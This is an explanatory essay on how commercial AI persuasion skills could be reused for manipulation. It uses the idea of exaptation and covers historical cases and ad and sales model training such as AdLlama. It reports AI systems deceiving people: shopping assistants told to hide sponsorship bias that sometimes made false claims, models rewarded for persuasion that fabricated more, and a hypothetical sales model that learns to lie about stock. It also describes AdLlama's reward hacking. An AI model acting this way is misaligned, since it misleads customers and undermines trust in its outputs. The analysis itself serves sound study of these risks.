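# AI persuasion skills trained for commerce and their reuse for manipulation

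## Exaptation, persuasion and manipulation

Companies use AI models to write advertisements, recommend products, close sales and keep customers talking. A model that a business has trained or instructed for such work is a commercial persuader. Someone who can talk a customer into a purchase can often talk the same person into other things, and the same may be true of a model. In biology, an exaptation is a trait that evolved for one use and later came to serve another. The concept helps in working out whether persuasion skills from commerce could be used for manipulation, and what that would take.

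*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose one title from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and the assistant always listed the sponsored book first. In one version, they instructed the model to ignore the sponsorship mark. In another, they instructed it to make sponsored books seem far more attractive than the rest and never to admit doing so. They changed only the written instructions and did not retrain the models. Readers chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time under the neutral instructions and 61.2% of the time under the persuasive ones.

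Suppose the operator, the business that deploys the model and writes its instructions, edits that page again so that the assistant recommends a ballot measure on rents instead of novels. The model is the same, and presumably so are the habits that Salvi and colleagues found in the transcripts, such as tying a recommendation to the reader's stated tastes and attaching caveats to every other option. The goal, the facts the assistant needs and the harm to a person it misleads are different. Salvi and colleagues think the same capability could in principle be used for political microtargeting, the fitting of political messages to individuals or small groups. However, they tested only e-books, and people may hold on to their politics more firmly than to their taste in books.

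### Where the term comes from

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba coined the word "exaptation" in *Exaptation* (1982). They objected that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection built for their present role and for any feature that is useful now, whatever its history. They reserved "adaptation" for the first kind and proposed "exaptation" for features that evolved for some other use, or for none, and took on their present role later. Darwin had already discussed an example, the unfused joints in a young mammal's skull. These joints ease birth, but young birds and reptiles have them too and hatch from eggs, so selection did not build the joints for birth.

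Gould and Vrba's best-known example is feathers. In the scenario they discuss, feathers first evolved to keep an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped a running ancestor of birds catch insects, and flight came later. They used this history to illustrate their vocabulary and did not vouch for its accuracy. At each step, an old structure took on a new role, and selection then reshaped it for that role. They called this reshaping secondary adaptation and expected to find it almost everywhere, because a structure is unlikely to suit a new role perfectly from the start.

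Sometimes a trait is reused with very little reshaping. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water and hunts fish in their shade. Its wings look no different from those of closely related species that do not hunt this way, and only the posture is an adaptation for fishing. The shopping assistant with political instructions is similar, because only the instructions adapt the model to its new use.

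### The concept in technology

*The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002) applied the idea to machines. James Russell designed the compact disc to spare listeners the wear and poor sound of vinyl records, and researchers at the same laboratory then used it to store large quantities of experimental data. Edison meant the phonograph for office dictation and sold it as a dictating machine for ten years. Other people added a coin slot and placed it in funfairs and seaside resorts, and this primitive jukebox became its first major use. Edison had not included the jukebox in the list of ten possible uses for the phonograph that he published in 1878.

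Dew and colleagues see a common sequence in such histories. An inventor adapts a technology to one task, someone carries it into a new field with few changes, and people in that field then adapt it further. This happens largely because reusing technology is much cheaper than creating it. Westinghouse, for example, needed only a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to turn existing wireless equipment into a radio set for the mass market. Dew and colleagues also argue that nobody can write a finite list in advance of all the uses people may find for a technology. If so, any list of forbidden uses that a developer writes for a persuasive model will have gaps. They add that exaptation normally requires somebody to notice a dormant effect and deliberately exploit it.

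The term "exaptation" has fared better in technology than in evolutionary biology, where it originated. *Exapting Exaptation*, a short paper by Larson, Stephens and colleagues from Durham University, counted articles in the field and found that use of the word had declined relative to "adaptation" since 1997. It attributes the decline to the lack of a clear boundary between the two concepts. Most traits are under several selective pressures at once, and every trait descends from an earlier version that worked differently, so every adaptation could also count as an exaptation. A post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, argues more bluntly that a change of function needs no new term. Penguin wings, for example, are older structures that selection modified for swimming.

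Larson and colleagues think the boundary is easier to find when designers have a purpose. Engineers used microwaves in radar to detect objects, and somebody later chose to heat food with them. Larson and colleagues would reserve "exaptation" for intentional changes of function like this. In *Pre-adaptation, exaptation and technology speciation*, Dew (2007) also prefers the term to the older "pre-adaptation", because "pre" suggests that someone foresaw the later use.

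AI models fit the technological version of the concept fairly well. A developer can keep records of what it rewarded in training, whereas no such records exist for the feather, and redirecting a model is usually a deliberate choice. Gould and Vrba's wider definition is still useful because a model can also pick up unintended skills as by-products of training. The persuasive ability of a general-purpose model may well be one of these.

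### How training selects a skill

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers have it predict each next word in a huge body of text, and after each guess an algorithm shifts the numbers to make the correct word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but isn't specialized for any particular task. Developers specialize it in post-training, where they may first supply examples of good answers to imitate. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses, each response receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more common. For a sales assistant, the score might be whether the customer bought. Because real customers are slow and expensive to consult, developers often use past ratings or clicks to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well a response would do, and use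 its predictions as the score.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber explain in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that the likeness between training and natural selection is formal. In a simple reinforcement model, each success adds weight to the response that produced it. If one reads the weights as shares of a population and the scores as reproductive success, the same model describes evolution, in which successful types spread until they dominate. It is therefore reasonable to ask what training selected a skill for.

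By the same philosophers' test, a new use becomes a new function when a thing is changed to serve that use better. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children took to it and the manufacturer started selling it as one, adding colours and moulds to improve it. Many people use WD-40, a product for driving water out of machine parts, as a lubricant. But there is little sign that the manufacturer has altered the basic product to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues still count it as a water displacer. The shopping assistant with a page of political instructions is like WD-40 in this respect. If a campaign then retrained it on voters' reactions, its political skill would become an adaptation.

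### Four questions for any case

Four questions help to analyze any suspected case of reuse: what did training select the skill for, which part of it is kept, what must someone add, and what is the new use?

None of the five models in the bookshop specialized in selling books, so selling novels was already a reuse of existing skills. The skills that would carry over to politics probably include drawing out a person's preferences and fitting the pitch to them. The operator would have to add accurate material about the ballot measure, a way to reach voters and perhaps a way around the model developer's rules. Exaptation is morally neutral, so the new use needs to be assessed separately. An operator could also use the same assistant to encourage flu vaccination, which many people would welcome.

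### Lies that a reward teaches

Suppose a company rewards its sales model only for completed sales. Some of the model's responses falsely claim that only two items are left in stock. The claim increases sales by making customers hurry, so training makes it more common. The lying is an adaptation even if nobody at the company wanted it, because the reward selected it for increasing sales. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) provides evidence that this danger is real. It found that rewarding models only for shifting a listener's beliefs more than quadrupled their fabrications.

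A competitor might penalise false claims throughout training, so that its model learns to listen, explain the product and answer objections truthfully. If a fraudster then gets access to the model, gives it a brochure for a worthless investment and tells it to sell, the model's patience and clarity will help the fraud. This is exaptation, because the company's reward did not favour fraud but trained skills that a fraudster can use. A better reward would not have removed those skills, since they are also what makes the model useful to the company.

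The two cases need different remedies. If a reward leads the model to lie, the developer has to change the reward, penalise false claims and check the model's conduct in its ordinary work. Restricting access would achieve little, because the model harms the company's own customers during its intended use. Useful controls against the fraudster include limiting who can obtain the model and who can rewrite its instructions, having it refuse certain tasks and monitoring what operators do with it. As a rough test, if the model already lies to customers before anyone redirects it, the problem is in its training.

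Real cases can be mixed. A fraudster can also use a model that learned to lie to make sales, and then both sets of controls matter. Instructions can also lead a model to make some false claims without any sales training. In the bookshop experiment, the assistants instructed to persuade occasionally made claims about sponsored books that the catalogue showed to be false.

Much of this would usually be called dual use. The term originally meant technology with both civilian and military applications. An article in The Conversation gives the example of thiodiglycol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The term is now also used more broadly. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to any research, data or technology that can serve different purposes and bring both benefit and harm, such as behavioural research that can support a health campaign or manipulate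 public opinion.

Commercial persuaders are dual-use in this wider sense, but the label describes only what a thing could do, not how it gained that ability. It would apply to both the lying sales model and the honest one in the fraudster's hands. Exaptation is narrower because it requires an original function and a later change. It also draws attention to what the new user has to add, which a developer or regulator may be able to withhold.

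### Persuasion and manipulation

Recommending a ballot measure is not manipulation in itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, gives the most useful definitions. It uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist, unlike coercion, which works by threats and other "irresistible incentives". Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

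They define AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts). The output must also be likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but manipulation does not require a lie.

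El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation damages a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well. Rational persuasion does not, though it can still end badly, just as someone can harm a child by serving a nutritious meal without knowing of the child's allergy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 10,101 people, measured process and outcome separately. The frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict how successful the messages were. Whether a model changes people's minds is therefore poor evidence of whether it used manipulation.

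Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Insurance is a harder case because every statement in a pitch can be true. Suppose an assistant tells a new parent that if they die without life cover, their family may lose the house. The statement is frightening, but the fear is relevant to the decision because life cover is meant to protect against such a loss. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can inform good reasoning. If the assistant also gives the likelihood of an early death, the price and the cheaper alternatives, the pitch looks like rational persuasion.

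Suppose instead that the assistant has learned from earlier messages that this parent is anxious. It leaves out the likelihood, mentions the lost house five times and describes one ruined family as though such cases were common. El-Sayed and colleagues say fearmongering includes exaggerating minor dangers through repetition and treating isolated incidents as trends. They also list selective omission as a way to distort a choice, and warn that tailoring a message makes such tactics more effective on anxious people. This second pitch is manipulative by their definition, although a program that checked each sentence for accuracy would pass it.

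## Persuasion techniques that changed purpose before AI

People repurposed persuasion techniques long before anyone trained a model to sell. The best-documented cases come from public relations, online advertising and web design. The same four questions apply to each case, including what the technique was first used for and what it was later used for. How well it worked in its new use is a separate question, and several famous cases look weaker when one looks for measured effects.

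### From war publicity to Guatemala

During the First World War, the publicist Edward Bernays worked for the Committee on Public Information, the US government agency that promoted the war to Americans, as dusan (2012) recounts in *Edward L. Bernays*. A decade later, in *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) described what business could learn from the wartime campaign. Its publicists had appealed to people directly through pictures, print and speech. They had also won over the leaders of churches, clubs and trade groups, who shaped their members' opinions. Bernays thought it natural to ask whether "a similar technique" would work in peacetime.

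His peacetime example is velvet, which had gone out of fashion, leaving its manufacturers facing ruin. Their agent persuaded Paris designers to use velvet and arranged for aristocrats to wear it. American magazines and newspapers reported the new fashion, department stores followed, and customers bought velvet because it was in style.

The claim that these persuasion techniques were invented during the First World War calls for some caution, partly because *Propaganda* promoted Bernays's own profession. The book also traces that profession to the early 1900s, when insurance companies sought advice on their public image after a run of scandals. The war probably expanded a set of techniques that publicists already had.

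*Watch Out for the Top Banana* (Tye, 2006) gives the fullest account of what Bernays did next, based on 53 boxes of his papers that the Library of Congress opened after he died in 1995. In the early 1940s the United Fruit Company hired him to sell more bananas, especially in winter. He promoted the fruit as healthy and campaigned to get it into hotels, railway dining cars and summer camps. He also set up the Middle America Information Bureau, which sent articles about the region to newspapers across the country. One of its writers later recalled that he had known little about Latin America and had relied mostly on material from United Fruit.

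Guatemala's elected government then became a threat to the company. President Jacobo Árbenz, who took office in 1951, began to redistribute uncultivated land from large plantations, and in March 1953 his government took 210,000 acres from United Fruit. Bernays had been warning of communist influence there for years. He advised the company to raise the alarm so loudly that the United States would step in. He chose ten large magazines and proposed a slightly different story for each, some of them by writers the company would hire. In January 1952 he took a party of publishers and editors on a two-week tour of the region. Bernays maintained that they could go where they liked and talk to anyone, but Thomas McCann, then a young publicist at United Fruit, wrote that the company had carefully staged what they saw and heard.

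Bernays took most of his method from the banana work, including ready-to-print articles, stories fitted to each outlet, and appeals to the public through people it already trusted, but he now wanted American action against a foreign government. He added a network of informants in Central America and a confidential list of about 100 writers, some of whom received the informants' reports. In June 1954 an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, crossed the border from Honduras with 200 men the CIA had recruited and trained. Nine days later a military junta took power.

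Nobody measured how much of this was Bernays's doing. McCann remembered "a complete turnaround in the reportage" and thought the company got good value for fees he put at more than $100,000 a year. But United Fruit also employed a well-connected Washington lobbyist and two other public relations experts, and it had friends in the Eisenhower administration. At the height of McCarthyism, many officials needed little persuading. Johnstone (2025), in *Developing American Business*, concludes that Bernays alone did not make the administration support a coup, but that his publicity contributed to the belief among officials and other elites that Árbenz was part of a global communist plot. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion, since McCann's testimony covers only the change in newspaper coverage, not what Eisenhower would have done without that change.

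Bernays kept offering the method to new causes. In 1961 he advised an advertising agency that worked for the government of South Vietnam, and his plans included another information centre. By 1970 he was proposing a handbook for people who wanted to organise against the war in Indochina, but no publisher accepted it.

### Facebook's advertising tools in 2016

Facebook built its advertising tools for businesses looking for customers. An advertiser can choose an audience by age, location, gender and interests. It can also upload a list of people and have Facebook find similar users, whom Facebook calls a lookalike audience. The software works the same way whether a shoe shop uploads its past customers or a political campaign uploads its known supporters.

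Cambridge Analytica, the best-known political user of these tools, was the main brand of SCL, a British group of companies. It became notorious for building personality profiles of voters from Facebook data and claiming it could use them to influence elections. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an investigation in 2017. In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described its findings from 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data.

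SCL's methods turned out to be ordinary. It downloaded free, widely used data-science software and tested standard models to see which predicted best. It then used the models to score voters on traits such as partisanship and grouped similar voters for targeted advertising. A Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, placed advertisements for SCL's clients on Facebook and elsewhere. The ICO found that the models had some success with people whose data SCL had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried that the company's public statements didn't match its work.

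The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica had played no part in Britain's EU referendum campaign, beyond some early enquiries involving UK Independence Party membership data. It could not establish which of the Facebook data, if any, had gone into a particular part of an American campaign. These findings undermine the claim that Cambridge Analytica had a uniquely powerful technique. The ICO did not try to estimate how many votes the advertising moved, because it was investigating the handling of personal data.

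Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans and bought some advertisements. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content over two years. The estimate did much to spread alarm, but it includes everyone who might have seen at least one item, so someone who scrolled past a single post counts as much as a devoted follower.

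The evidence for Twitter is much better. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts, but 1% of the users in the sample accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about four of these posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mostly to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

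Eady and colleagues then found no meaningful relationship between users' exposure and changes in their positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates stood, or in how they voted. Their model's estimate was a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin, one of the closest states, by 0.77 points, and Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states as well to win the election.

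A large effect from the Twitter posts looks unlikely, but the study is observational, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect. It also covers only Twitter, leaving out Facebook advertisements and the hacking of political opponents. The heavily exposed users were mostly committed Republicans, so the study offers little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

The platforms had built sharing features to spread what users liked, and the agency used them to spread its own posts. Beyond the platforms themselves, it needed only false identities, something to post and people willing to share it. By election day, retweets from ordinary accounts produced between 75% and 80% of exposures to its posts.

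### Consumer records in a voter database

Data also changed purpose in the Cambridge Analytica case. By September 2015, according to the ICO, SCL held records from the data companies Acxiom and Infogroup with about 500 facts on each of 160 million Americans. Companies buy such files to decide who should receive a catalogue or a credit card offer. SCL combined these records with voter files, which held only about 50 facts per person, to predict people's politics.

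Some of the Facebook data came from an even more distant source, an app with a personality quiz run by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, for a total of as many as 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan's company contracted to sell the data, or scores derived from it, to SCL. The two companies matched about 30 million people to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. The Facebook pages someone liked could then help predict whether they leaned Republican.

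A campaign can use a consumer file to choose whom to approach, but the file contains no persuasive skill, so the campaign still has to decide what to say, write it and deliver it. SCL therefore had to add the matching, the models, the messages and a firm to place the advertisements, much more than Bernays had to add to his publicity methods. It is unknown whether the consumer records made those advertisements any more persuasive.

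### Pre-ticked boxes in political fundraising

A pre-ticked box treats inaction as consent. A customer who overlooks it may pay for faster delivery or a subscription. Unlike a sales pitch, the box gives no reason to agree and works partly because some people don't read the page carefully. EFF's *Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks* (2021) notes that such boxes are common well beyond politics.

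In the summer of 2020, the donation pages of several Republican campaigns had a pre-ticked box that made a gift repeat every month. During September and October, about half of the large campaigns switched to weekly gifts. Victor Amelino, a 78-year-old Californian, gave Trump's campaign $990 in early September, and the payment recurred seven more times, for a total of almost $8,000. Election Law Blog's *Must-read Shane Goldmacher NYT piece* quotes the New York Times report of the case.

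This reuse is the best measured of the cases here. *Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 large campaigns that raised money through WinRed, the main Republican payment platform, eight of which added the weekly-donation box. Because those eight added it on different dates, the researchers could separate its effect from the general rush of giving before an election. The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before a campaign added the box to 10.1% in the week after. The paper attributes $43.5 million in donations to the box, 10.6% of everything the eight campaigns received after adding it.

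It is harder to tell how many of these donors meant to give every week. The box led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds of weekly donations and had no detectable effect on refunds of other gifts. Donors also didn't give less elsewhere to offset the weekly payments, as they might have if they had noticed them. In a small pilot experiment, about half of the people shown a similar box during a purchase overlooked it. But the extra refunds were a small part of the $43.5 million. Presumably some donors were content to give weekly, while others never noticed the payments or didn't ask for their money back.

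The press reported much larger refund figures. Between mid-October and the end of December 2020, Trump's campaign, the national party and their joint accounts made more than 530,000 online refunds worth $64.3 million, according to an article quoted by Election Law Blog. Joe Biden's campaign and its equivalent committees made 37,000, worth $5.6 million. Fox News' *Trump campaign and allies refund $122M to WinRed donors* puts Biden's total for the whole year at $21 million. These totals include refunds made for any reason, such as gifts above the legal limit, so the box did not cause all of them. The $2.9 million estimate is narrower because it isolates the effect of the change to weekly payments on pages, many of which already had a monthly box.

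The campaign defended itself by saying that only 0.87% of its transactions had led to a formal credit card dispute, SBS's *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars* reports. That rate leaves out anyone who asked the campaign directly for a refund or never noticed the charge. WinRed added in *The Facts the NYT Ignored* that Democrats and their platform ActBlue had long used pre-ticked boxes too. EFF did find a pre-ticked box for monthly gifts on a Democratic committee's page, though its wording was larger and much clearer.

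The box was therefore already established in politics by 2020. The Republican campaigns added the shorter interval, which required only an edit to a web page and was a small example of what Gould and Vrba called secondary adaptation.

### The popcorn experiment that never happened

In the summer of 1957, the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had found a way to advertise to people without their noticing. He said he had flashed messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola onto the screen for 1/3000 of a second at a time during the film *Picnic* at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Vicary claimed that popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

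The announcement caused alarm. In November, according to *The Subliminal*, the American broadcasters' association asked its 300 member stations not to use such messages while it considered them. According to Scientific American, Vicary admitted five years after the announcement that he had faked the study. In *A virtual social H‐bomb*, Fullerton (2010) reviewed accounts from the period and judged many of the reactions "wildly overblown". He attributed them largely to the fearful intellectual climate in the United States at the time.

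The CIA considered the technique too. *The Operational Potential of Subliminal Perception*, a secret article by Gafford that the agency later released, examines whether an intelligence officer could use hidden messages to make someone do what they would normally resist. The officer would need a message that triggered the right motive, and a flash strong enough to register but too weak to notice. That threshold varies between people and over time in the same person. Researchers usually found it through long preparation with a cooperative subject, and an intelligence target would be unlikely to cooperate. Even if the message worked, the target would notice their own strange behaviour and might resist. Gafford concluded that the technique's feasibility was "exceedingly limited".

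Later experiments offer only slight support for Vicary's idea. In the two experiments reported in *Beyond Vicary’s fantasies*, hidden flashes of the brand name Lipton Ice made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* describes an attempt to repeat this kind of result. A first experiment with 230 people hinted at an effect. A second, with 146 people whom the researchers had made as thirsty as possible, found no effect.

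People could have settled much of the 1957 debate over subliminal advertising by asking whether it worked in advertising. Vicary had no evidence that it sold popcorn, so there was no proven technique for anyone to reuse in politics or espionage.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

These cases show that people can redirect persuasion techniques, but not how often they do, because historians and journalists mostly write about the times when somebody did. Suppose advertisers develop a thousand techniques, and political operatives try fifty and get results from five. If histories record only those five, every technique a reader finds will have changed purpose successfully, although the true rate was one in two hundred. Gafford's article is valuable because it records a reuse that someone considered and rejected. Most such decisions probably leave no public trace.

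The same problem affects any list of features that the successful cases share. Bernays, for example, relied on contacts in the press. To learn whether such contacts make reuse more likely, a researcher would need to know how many well-connected publicists never did political work.

Because of secrecy, the known cases could also understate how often techniques are reused. The details of Bernays's informants became public only after his death, some forty years after the coup, and other successful operations may have stayed hidden altogether.

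A case's fame is a poor guide to its effect. Cambridge Analytica is the best-known case, but nobody has shown that its profiles changed an election. The much less famous weekly donation box raised tens of millions of dollars. Its effect is known so precisely partly because American law requires payment platforms to report every contribution. No comparable data exist for Guatemala, but that does not mean the effect there was small.

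### What the cases have in common

The new users of these techniques got what they needed mainly by hiring, buying, signing up or copying, and seldom had to break in anywhere. Bernays worked for paying clients, Facebook sold advertising to almost anyone, and data companies sold their files. The Internet Research Agency could open Twitter accounts for free, and any campaign could copy a pre-ticked box. Kogan's data fits this pattern least well. In May 2014 Facebook refused his request for extended access because it would have breached the company's terms, yet his app went on collecting data through a grace period for existing apps.

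How much the new users had to add varied from case to case. The donation box needed little, and the Russian accounts only a little more. In Guatemala, however, United Fruit paid for years of publicity and lobbying and the CIA supplied the soldiers, while the consumer files were useless for persuasion until SCL had matched and modelled them. In all these cases, the new users could rely on known methods, but money, local knowledge and access to an audience were harder to obtain.

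The weakest claim is that rules for the first use did not cover the second. British data protection law already applied to the political use of personal data, and the ICO imposed fines under it, including £500,000 on Facebook. The evidence from the donation boxes is mixed. The Federal Election Commission unanimously asked Congress to ban them, which suggests a gap in federal election law. But the attorneys general of four states had begun investigating under their own powers. WinRed sued to stop them, arguing that federal law overrode the states' authority, and a federal judge dismissed the suit, as Election Law Blog reports.

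Late enforcement was a more consistent problem than missing rules. Facebook paid its fine in November 2019, three years after the election that made Cambridge Analytica notorious. The attorneys general first wrote to WinRed in April 2021, five months after the 2020 election, when the campaigns had already spent much of the money.

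## How models are trained to advertise and sell

People had to learn or copy the older techniques one by one. When a company trains a model to persuade, it decides what to reward, and the resulting skill is stored in a file of numbers. The fullest public account of such training comes from Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements so that more people click on them.

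### How AdLlama learned to rank advertisements

AdLlama works inside a Meta tool called Text Generation. An advertiser enters an ad, such as a bookshop's invitation to spend the weekend with a new book, and the tool suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and run up to five versions at once.

Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a simpler model, a version of its Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. This model learned to imitate a larger model's rewrites of existing advertisements, which followed instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" or "pose as a question". A second version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Neither version learned from how well advertisements had performed.

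Meta already had performance data because many advertisers wrote several texts for one advertisement and let Meta test them against each other, with the same picture, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues could therefore attribute differences in click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, to the wording. They kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs, each with one text labelled the winner and the other the loser. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks, give or take eight by chance, so the worse of two similar texts must sometimes have been labelled the winner.

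They used the pairs to train a reward model. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry rule, turns its scores for two texts into a prediction:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the bookshop's first text scores 2.3 and its second 1.3. The gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the first text will win about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 12.3 and 11.3 would give the same result.

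Training adjusts the reward model to give the texts that actually won the highest possible probability. If the second text had won, the model would have given that result only a 27% chance, and the algorithm would narrow the gap. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for random guessing. It is weak at judging any single advertisement, but it can still be useful as a training signal because a small bias towards better wording adds up over millions of texts.

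### What the writer tries to maximise

The next stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the scores. For an original advertisement x and a new version y, the writing model learned to maximise the average value of

r(x, y) − β × drift − α × length(y)

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score, used as a proxy for clicks. Drift, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is how far the ad-writing model's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Penalizing drift keeps the text close to ordinary advertising English. The last term penalizes each token (a word or part of a word) because the model otherwise tended to write too much. The weights β and α set how much each penalty counts.

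In a hypothetical example, the drift penalty β is 0.05 and the length penalty α is 0.01 per token. A 40-token text with a predicted reward of 2.0 and a drift of 8 scores 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.2. A plainer 20-token text with a predicted reward of 1.7 and a drift of 2 scores 1.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4. Training would favour the plainer text even though the reward model predicts that it will attract fewer clicks.

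Even with the penalties, after a certain amount of training the predicted reward kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The writing model had probably begun to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues checked the writing model against a second reward model, trained on different data, and against a small number of human judgements. They then chose a version from before the text got worse.

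The formula has no term for truth, so an exaggeration can score as high as a good explanation. The main safeguard was the advertiser, who had to select a variation before Facebook would show it.

### The 2024 trial and later systems

In a ten-week trial from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers access to either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), or about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a plausible range from less than 1% to about 13%, so the evidence that AdLlama raised click-through rates is stronger than the evidence for how much it raised them.

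Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, so part of the gain may have come from giving Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from. Meta ran the trial itself and measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. AdLlama had also been trained on a single batch of past data, without testing new wording on real readers and learning from their responses.

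Baidu, the Chinese search company, has since trained a model to write advertisements that lead to conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training reward that combines predicted conversions with scores for quality and variety. In a live test, the share of views that led to a click and then a conversion was 9.19% higher than with Baidu's older system. The increase was 5.25% for a model that had only imitated successful advertisements.

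Wang and colleagues also trained partial versions of the system, adding one reward at a time, which shows what the conversion reward does. The first version, rewarded only for length and format, scored 0.881 for semantic quality, which covers correctness, relevance and the avoidance of risky claims. Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, from 0.128% to 0.450%, but semantic quality fell to 0.658. Once the reward also covered variety and semantic quality, the quality score rose to 0.935 and predicted conversions dropped to 0.184%.

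So much of the predicted gain had come from texts that would score lower on a quality check. But the scores are automatic, and the lower quality could reflect irrelevant text as much as false claims.

Meta has built generated text into a much larger set of products. More than 8 million advertisers use its generative tools, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. The text generator now uses an advertiser's past results to suggest different angles, and a feature called brand memory learns a company's tone from its earlier advertisements. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes another tool, open to selected advertisers since June, that identifies which advertisements work, generates new ones from them and tests those.

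This loop does not require retraining, because a model can adjust its writing to last week's results if they are included in its instructions. PPC Land does not report how Meta trained its current ad-writing model, so it is unclear how much of AdLlama's method Meta still uses.

Newer tools also handle advertising tasks other than writing text. *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (Meio & Mensagem, October 2026) reported that advertisers could set up a Meta campaign by conversation and find an audience by describing it in ordinary language. Amazon Ads (2026) offers one agent that produces advertisements in hours and another that cuts campaign setup from weeks to minutes. Amazon says advertisers who used the second agent for targeting in an early test paid 16% less for each customer they gained.

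### Teaching a model to hold a sales conversation

Unlike an advertisement, which has to work on the first attempt, a salesperson can ask questions before making a pitch. Meta has also moved into selling through conversation. More than 1 million businesses use its Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to PPC Land, and the agent can recommend products, book appointments and complete sales.

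In a good sales conversation, the seller finds out what the customer needs, answers objections and proposes a next step. Training a model to do this is harder than training it to write a single text, because the sale comes at the end and it is difficult to tell which earlier replies led to it. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by scoring each reply separately.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied telemarketing in *AI-Salesman*. They first built a set of 2,000 partly synthetic calls. One model played a customer with a given personality, another played the seller, and a third tracked the conversation and gave the seller examples from real calls. They then scored replies by comparing them with an expert's.

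They then trained a small model by reinforcement learning. At each turn, the model writes out some reasoning before it replies. The reward is higher if the reasoning is fluent and makes the expert's actual reply more probable. Suppose a customer says the fee is too high and the expert explains what it covers. Reasoning that identifies the customer's worry about value would make that answer easier to predict, so training would reinforce that reasoning. Smaller rewards depend on the format, the length and how similar the reply is to the expert's, but no reward depends on closing a sale.

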